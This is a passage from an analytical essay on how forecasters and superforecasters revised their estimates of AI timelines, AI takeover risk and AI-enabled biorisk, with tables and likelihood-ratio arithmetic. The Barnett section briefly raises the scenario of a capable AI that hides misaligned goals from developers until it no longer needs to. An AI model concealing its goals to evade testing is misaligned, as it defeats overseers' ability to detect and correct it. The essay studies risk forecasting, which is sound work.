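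Most of the gap between Carlsmith and the May group comes from the fifth premise, that a disaster that has already done a trillion dollars of damage would keep growing until people lost control for good. The group's estimate was lower than his by a factor of 8 on that premise, 2.6 on the fourth and 2.4 on the last, for a combined factor of about 49. On the first three premises, the group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith by a combined factor of two, which reduces the overall gap to about 25. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics. If the group had accepted his 95% there, the product of its estimates would have been about 0.5%.

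Individual estimates varied widely. In September 2022, five of the 21 superforecasters gave overall estimates of 5% or more, and the highest was 15%, three times Carlsmith's figure. Others were far below one in a million. The ten reviewers with expertise in AI had a median of 0.15%. Of the other eleven, eight gave a single number, and their median was 0.35%. Expertise in AI does not seem to have made superforecasters more worried, though the groups are tiny.

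Some reviewers appear not to have trusted the result of multiplying their answers together. One AI expert's six answers multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%, about 700 times as high. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Good Judgment had asked reviewers whether breaking the argument into stages might mislead them, since people tend to move their estimate for each step towards the middle and forget that the later steps assume the earlier ones. Reviewers whose two figures differ widely may have taken that worry seriously, or they may have answered the separate questions carelessly.

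The superforecasters gave higher figures over a longer period. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put a 6% chance on existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, although they had given an 80% chance that it would be possible to build Carlsmith's systems by then. The definitions differ, and Carlsmith accepts that the two answers are compatible, but he wonders whether the definitions justify so wide a gap.

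He did not change his view much. The written reviews had not persuaded him, superforecasters have little track record on questions this distant, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Higher numbers would have made him more worried, so by conservation of expected evidence the lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried. But the change was small because he thought he would have predicted lower numbers anyway. The XPT results also supported less worry, as did financial markets and academic economists, who mostly do not expect AI to cause explosive growth.

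Carlsmith also noted that superforecasters' written arguments might not reflect what they know. Much of the disagreement is over how much weight to give each consideration, and skilled forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it.

This argument-driven forecaster lowered his confidence because of outside-view evidence. The change was small, but it would be unexpected if such forecasters listened only to arguments.

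### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left an unusually full record of their forecasts. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, where the two wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

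| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | — |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | — |
| November 2020 | 2030 | — |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | — | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | — |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are reconstructions. For example, Kokotajlo's entry of 2070 is inferred from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 answer was about passing a point of no return.

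Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved most in 2020, from 2050 to 2030. OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, between those two answers, but there is no recorded reason for the change. By early 2022 he expected AGI around 2029, and he later wrote that events had mostly gone as he expected. His median moved two years earlier in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. The AI Futures Project connects that change with his joining OpenAI, so ChatGPT may not have influenced it.

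In August 2021 he also published a prediction, in the form of a story describing AI year by year up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judges that a reader who missed the date could mistake the story for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Evidence like this is needed to tell whether someone who stayed worried had good reason to or was just stubborn. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the story against what happened.

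In 2021 Lifland expected transformative AI around 2060 and generally assumed, as a base-rate reasoner would, that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. By July 2022 he had moved to 2050, after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on two standard tests, of competition mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 he was at 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks the reasons were probably GPT-4 and faster progress than he had expected. In mid-2024 he moved his date another three years earlier, which he attributes at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

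Both men pushed their dates back during 2025. Kokotajlo found Lifland and a colleague's arguments for longer timelines persuasive, and suspected that slower gains from larger training runs had also shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in their forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, that outside critics had found some of the errors. He then moved to 2035 after a new version of the model.

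As with the Metaculus dates, the passing of time may explain some of this delay. But between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half. The passing of time could account for at most nine months of either change, and the rest was a loss of confidence in rapid progress.

Within months, Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this as the point when a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Much of the change came from faster growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes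 in half of its attempts. They had thought the time horizon doubled every five and a half months, but after new results they put the doubling time at four months (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland).

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder must be. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three years. He cut that to one year because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The sales of coding tools and the confidence of researchers at AI companies also influenced him somewhat.

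By April 2026 Kokotajlo's AGI median was a little over three years away, about as far off as it had been in April 2025. A reader who saw only those two forecasts would think he had simply moved the date about a year later as a year passed. An update later in 2026 brought the team's dates slightly closer again, but the forecasters now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. That makes the newer dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, so they do not belong at the end of the table.

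Kokotajlo's risk estimate has barely moved. In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* that there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He gave 70% again two years later on a podcast, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), whose listing presents the figure as the chance of human extinction. Hamamoto, writing on the blog of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, says Kokotajlo corrects this in the interview, explaining that he means a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. Such a catastrophe is considerably different from extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers', would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would require very little of it.

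Kokotajlo's estimate has stayed at 70%, but a long slowdown in AI development could lower it. In a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he cited about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the United States and China agreed to slow development for a decade, as his team had just proposed. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like that plan happening at 5% to 20%. He worries because he expects companies to run out of time to make AI safe, and moving his arrival date from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2029 adds far less than the decade he thinks they need.

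Lifland's forecasts show how loosely a person's AGI timeline can be connected to their estimate of the risk. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, writing under his username in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022). Two months earlier, he had given 2050 as his median date for AGI. He was already as worried as many people with much shorter timelines.

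He is also a superforecaster, and Alexander reports that he ranks first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. People skilled at short-run forecasting already disagreed about AI risk before the chatbot existed. Samotsvety (2022), a group of highly rated forecasters to which he belongs, published a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by then, both excluding worlds where some other catastrophe comes first. Together these imply about a 31% chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives. That is roughly 25 times the 1.25% implied by the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument (1% divided by 80%), although their estimate runs only to 2070.

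### Barnett's case for worrying less

Language models also gave some people a reason to lower their estimates. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published an argument that people at MIRI in particular should have become less pessimistic. It has four steps:

1. Earlier writing on AI risk held that it would be extremely hard to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and the machine blows the building up, which does move her outside.
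2. GPT-4 judges such cases much as an ordinary person would. It knows that blowing up the building is a terrible way to rescue someone.
3. Developers therefore have something close to the missing specification. They can ask a model to rate an outcome and use its ratings to train or supervise other systems.
4. They have it before anyone has built an AI capable of taking over, so one part of the problem has turned out easier than many worriers expected.

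Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that people can now consult a usable description of human values, and he thought the older writing had treated obtaining one as a large part of the difficulty.

Whether GPT-4 should lower a risk estimate depends on what each side would have predicted. Suppose someone puts the risk at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. She would have given AI at this stage of development a 50% chance of showing GPT-4's moral judgement in a world heading for catastrophe, and an 80% chance in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 50/80, or 0.625, so her estimate falls to about 29%. If she had thought that level of judgement equally likely in both worlds, as Yudkowsky says he did, the ratio would be 1 and her estimate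 should stay at 40%. Much of the argument has therefore been about how to read essays from the 2000s and 2010s.

Two doubts remain even if Barnett is right. A model that judges ordinary cases well may judge badly when a much stronger system searches for outcomes that earn high ratings, because the search will find the model's mistakes. Good answers also do not show what a system will do when it has power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it had them and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers could not simply test for the failure and fix it. Barnett's evidence is about whether people can describe what they want, and it does little to rule out that kind of deception.

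His case still counts against the simple version of the claim, because he works through explicit arguments about how advanced AI will behave, and language models made him less worried. He remained interested in AI's power, since in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch AI also describes a disagreement between Mechanize and Lifland over how well AI's scores on standard tests measure its progress towards human-level ability. He may share his colleagues' view, and this kind of disagreement can lead people who accept the same test results to different dates for human-level AI.

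### Who gets noticed

These histories are a poor basis for estimating how many people changed their minds, because an eminent scientist who leaves Google to warn about AI is much more likely to make headlines than one who remains unconcerned. Suppose that among 1,000 prominent researchers, 40 became much more worried after ChatGPT and 40 became much less worried. If reporters covered half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, the public would hear about twenty researchers who became more worried and two who became less worried, even though the average opinion had not changed.

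People who publish repeated forecasts are also unusual. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how AI forecasters' dates have moved, and includes only people with at least two precise forecasts. According to it, most famous people in AI do not make specific predictions, and seldom revise the ones they do make. Most of the people it tracks moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Only one did so during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

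FutureSearch's author finds the pattern uncomfortable, since a good forecaster should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision. But these people read one another's work, use the same few measures of progress and sometimes work in the same office. Lifland says the same about his own change in 2024. A dozen of them revising in the same direction may amount to only two or three independent judgements.

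The worriers who appear steady are also a selected group. Somebody who stopped believing in AI risk in 2023 may have changed jobs and stopped writing about it, while Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo run organisations focused on that risk and still give interviews. The 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are a fairer group to follow, because Good Judgment recruited them before anyone could know how they would react to ChatGPT. New answers from the same 21 people would be better evidence about the claim than another dozen examples of well-known people changing their minds.

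## 2025: AI results that forecasters had thought unlikely

A coherent forecaster can change her estimate more in response to evidence she had thought unlikely. Few of the people in the previous section wrote down how likely they thought the evidence was, but the XPT's participants did. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had closed, and that September FRI compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

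Four of the outcomes concern what AI models can do. MATH is a set of competition math problems with free-form answers, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave these outcomes in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

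| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, superforecasters gave the four results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. Neither group put any of the four above 50%, so this progress should have surprised both, and the superforecasters more.

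### How much the four results count for

The last column gives likelihood ratios for a comparison between the two groups. Imagine an onlooker in 2022 who thought either group equally likely to have the better picture of how fast AI would improve. The Olympiad result alone should move her odds from 1:1 to 3.7:1 in the experts' favour, a probability of 79%. If the four results were independent, she could multiply the ratios:

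2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

She would then be more than 98% sure that the experts' view was more accurate. On the same assumption, the superforecasters had put the chance of all four results at about one in 32,000, and the experts had put it at about one in 500.

But the results are far from independent. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reviewed forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, including some he had commissioned, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He found that in June 2023 GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a version of it with extra training on mathematics held the MATH record. Someone who foresaw GPT-4 could have got both tests right but would probably have got both wrong otherwise, so multiplying the two ratios counts much of the same surprise twice.

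In the extreme case, any AI capable of Olympiad gold would be certain to achieve the other three results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, so the combined ratio would be 3.7. Reading comprehension doesn't follow from skill at mathematics, so the real ratio is probably somewhat higher. It should still be far below 65, because all four results depended on how quickly large language models improved.

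Even the separate ratios are approximate. For the three tests, the groups' probabilities are presumably for a score at least as high as the one achieved, but a strict likelihood ratio would use the probability of that exact score.

### Who had read the news

Some of the difference between the groups may have come from what they knew rather than how they reasoned. At the XPT's first stage, the superforecasters put the chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024 at only about 5%. Then, in July 2022, the model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better at that stage simply because they heard about Minerva in time, though he also thinks the superforecasters had poor intuitions about MATH.

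By the last stage, at least one participant had noticed that an earlier crowd forecast for the MATH benchmark was 12.7%, while the actual result was 50.3%, and took this as a warning not to underestimate future progress. This is base-rate reasoning with past AI forecasts as the reference class, and it supports predicting faster progress.

The experts also underestimated progress on MATH. Their median forecast for 2024 was about 80%, but the best score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). In his review of forecasters, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd above the XPT's experts, and the experts above its superforecasters. Anyone can join the Metaculus crowd, so following AI closely may have helped more than professional expertise did.

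### Why accuracy does not settle the dispute

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so their overall record gives no reason to put more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but they captured 10,000.

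The experts made the larger error on both. They were probably not the same people as the AI experts, but specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. Anyone with that tendency would look well informed about AI and badly informed about hydrogen, without special insight into either.

Short-run accuracy was also unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so neither side can use its forecasting record to support its estimate for 2100. The records still help measure how unexpected recent progress was, and the questions that close in 2030 will add to them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

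### Forecasters who were already worried

The claim under test is that argument-driven forecasters had expected roughly this kind of progress. The XPT's experts are a weak test of this because they held many different views of AI. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025, about a year ahead. The organisers recruited them mainly through the social media account and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

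| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

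This worried group's median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the tests, which supports the idea that people like them had little reason to be surprised. But they had a much easier task than the XPT's participants, who forecast about three years ahead and before ChatGPT's release. Many of the 421 respondents also knew how well OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had done on these tests. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

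They also underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Even people who expected AI to improve very fast did not foresee how quickly customers would start paying for it.

### From surprise to danger

A superforecaster who had given Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance clearly had to revise his view of how fast AI was improving. It's less clear that he had to revise his estimate of AI risk. The ratio of 3.7 compares two groups' expectations about capability. The ratio that matters for risk compares two kinds of future:

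P(gold by 2025 | AI extinction by 2100) / P(gold by 2025 | no AI extinction by 2100)

Under the limit on updating, a superforecaster who shared the group's median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 could raise that estimate to at most 0.38/0.023, or about 16.5%, after the Olympiad result. An increase that large would make sense only if the forecaster had thought such an extinction impossible unless AI won gold by 2025, which hardly anyone believes.

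Suppose instead that he thought fast progress made AI somewhat more dangerous. He might have given gold by 2025 a 4% chance in futures that end in AI extinction, against 2.3% overall. His estimate would then rise to:

0.38% × 4 / 2.3 ≈ 0.66%

So an outcome he had given a 1-in-43 chance would less than double his risk estimate. If he thought the danger didn't depend on the pace of progress, his estimate would stay at 0.38% without any inconsistency.

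He could have good reasons for thinking this. Many sceptics already expected powerful AI before 2100, so faster progress gives them little new evidence about whether it will exist. Catastrophe also requires more than skill at mathematics. The AI must have a reason to do harm or help someone who has one, it must be able to act in the physical world, and people must fail to stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate drew this distinction when they said evidence of autonomous replication would raise their estimates far more than a mathematical breakthrough would.

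On the other hand, a large enough error in forecasting AI capabilities can undermine the reasons for a low risk estimate. A forecaster who gave 0.38% partly because they suspected recent progress was mostly hype lost some of the support for that estimate in 2025, and should reconsider the risk as well as the timeline. But if the estimate was based on the difficulty of killing people in remote places, an AI's Olympiad medal is almost irrelevant. A group's median doesn't show which of these reasons its members had.

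### A condition that came true early

For one kind of danger, forecasters estimated how an AI capability would change the risk before AI models gained that capability. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain levels of skill.

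Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI, if tested in early 2026, would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study. The median respondent expected AI to match the best team only after 2030.

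By April 2025, o3 had already matched a top-performing team of virologists in a comparison by FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. FRI thinks models had probably also met another of the study's conditions, which was strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

Someone who gave the two median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of matching them, because 0.3% divided by 1.5% is 20%. If they put that chance at 10%, their estimate for the case where AI fell short must have been about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.3. Learning that AI had matched the virologists should raise their overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase. The claim under test predicts this kind of update for base-rate reasoners, but here the experts were committed to it too.

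Expecting governments and companies to adopt safeguards might have given her a reason to stop short of 1.5%. The experts also estimated the risk in a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

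Nobody seems to have published a repeat survey of the same 68 people, which would show whether they made the update. The closest substitute is a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median member of this panel also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. FRI began that project in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the virologists. The question was slightly broader because it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people.

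If the first panel's conditional forecasts had correctly predicted how people would react, the second panel's figure should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels may have differed, or many members of the second may not have known about the virology result. People may also overestimate how much a test score would alarm them.

The study also shows that superforecasters and experts sometimes agree about AI-related danger. In 2022, superforecasters and biorisk experts were further apart on engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their respective medians as 0.8% and 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, and 0.01% and 1% for extinction. The closer agreement in 2025 can't count as a narrowing, because the 2025 forecasts came from different people and concerned a smaller disaster in a single year. It fits the XPT's pattern of closer agreement on events that more closely resemble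 past ones.

### What happened in the laboratory

FRI had recruited the later panel to predict the results of a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

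The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a useful effect. If language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with models did better in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

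Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' strong test scores did not lead to more success. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also not have known how to use the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

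The panel's forecasts were too high, the opposite of the error in the XPT's AI forecasts. Its members had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to succeed. The second figure would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. But the superforecasters expected models to double the success rate, while the virologists expected them to raise it by only a third. The virologists' error was therefore more about how well novices would do without models than about how much models would help.

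Superforecasters can therefore underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how much it helps in practice. Many sceptics think new capabilities take a long time to change the world, and the trial gives them some support. However, it tested only models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Epoch AI argues that forecasters have underestimated how much AI helps with biological threats. Its 421 respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial, gives novices meaningful help, but a company's rating is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same model.

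Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 panel members answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median among these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Members could also see each other's predictions, and their forecasts ended up much closer together. The XPT's participants had seen each other's forecasts for months with little effect, so the shared experimental result may explain the convergence. Some members may also have just moved towards the group's view.

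Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, against 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. This was lower than the 1.5% the earlier panel had linked to a written test, even though success in a laboratory is much closer to the feared event. The panel did not expect an effect that large soon. Its median forecast of the success rate with models was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

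## 2025 to 2026: a panel that asks the same people again

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers AI much more broadly than the panel that forecast one narrow danger before and after the laboratory trial. FRI has now asked the same people one of LEAP's earliest questions twice. This avoids a problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where a change in who responds can look like a change of mind. LEAP also includes superforecasters, so it can show whether their forecasts and the experts' have moved closer together.

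### Who is on the panel

*Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI sends them a new "wave" of questions about once a month, usually on one theme. The experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and FRI weights the group's answers to match the US population.

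Philip Tetlock, chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), wants the panel to replace overconfident pronouncements in the debate with precise predictions that policymakers can use. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions this aim when introducing the fourth wave, which asked whether AI would speed up its own development.

LEAP's experts do not represent argument-driven forecasters well. The XPT's AI experts were about 30 volunteers, some of whom qualified by having published on AI's risks. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields, including economics, where most people do not expect AI to transform growth. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have said about imminent superintelligence.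 They also found that only about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Expected impact, asked twice

FRI asked its panel in the summer of 2025 (Wave 1), and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (Wave 8), how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Each panellist divided 100% between the levels, which gave an expected level.

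Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts minus superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

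Both groups raised their expected level, the superforecasters by about twice as much, so the gap between them more than halved in nine months. A superforecaster could raise their expected level by 0.39 by moving 39 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8, or 13 points from Level 7 to Level 10. Many seem to have done something like the former, since the level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest went from 7 in Wave 1 to 8 in Wave 8.

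Most individuals did not move far. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Those percentages suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. If all 60 superforecasters answered both times, at least 204 of the 264 were experts, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rises is roughly:

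√(0.9²/60 + 0.9²/204) ≈ 0.13 levels

The observed difference of 0.19 is about one and a half times its standard error. If both groups' expectations had risen equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The rises themselves are much more certain, since each is more than three times its standard error. So superforecasters and experts both came to expect more from AI, and the superforecasters' expectations probably rose more.

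This is the best evidence that the two groups are converging, because the same people answered the same question. But the question is about the size of AI's impact, and a large impact can be good. The superforecasters had come to expect almost as much change as the experts did, but they were more optimistic about it. In Wave 8, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

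The 2040 deadline also makes the answers depend on timing. Someone who moves their expected date for advanced AI from 2045 to 2038 should give higher levels more weight, even if their view of what the technology will do hasn't changed.

### Superforecasters now expect some milestones first

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system with a long list of capabilities was 14 years later than the experts'. In Wave 8, the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

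LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. FRI then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

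These dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so they are earlier than the dates by which each group gives AGI a 50% chance. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of agreement reaches a 50% chance overall when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The median expert put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057.

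The 2022 question defined advanced AI differently and was put to different people, so we can't conclude that experts pushed their date back from 2046 to 2050 or that superforecasters brought theirs forward by exactly 13 years. The change in which group gave the earlier date is more informative, because both groups answered the same question in each survey. But the medians are only three years apart, in the middle of the century, which is better read as agreement than as a sign that superforecasters expect advanced AI sooner.

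Superforecasters expected faster progress than the other groups by a clearer margin on a question about programming. It used METR's time horizon, but with an 80% success rate on software tasks instead of 50%. The median superforecaster expected the time horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

When Wave 8 opened, the record was an hour and a half, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time for METR's similar 50% measure at four and four and a half months, respectively. At that pace, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. Even the superforecasters therefore seem to have expected progress to slow, or doubted that the trend would hold on longer tasks. Both groups also forecast a record of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR added a model at three hours and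 six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

A base-rate reasoner can extrapolate a measured trend like this, which may be why the superforecasters no longer trail the experts on such questions. They could expect a test score to keep rising because it has risen so far, without accepting any argument about where AI is heading.

Wave 5 asked when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post left out the full report's description of disagreement about what the milestone would mean.

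The superforecasters' written explanations show why the omission matters. Many of the test's questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where a machine gains from more data. The human standard comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing the two requires statistical adjustment. FRI also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent noted that with enough attempts, a system would eventually pass by luck. A superforecaster could therefore give an early date because they thought the test was too easy.

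Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but it quoted the report accurately, and its complaint applies to the programming question too. An early date for passing a test is only weak evidence of how capable a forecaster thinks AI will be. The superforecasters' date may still have been too late. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a model matched but did not beat superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026.

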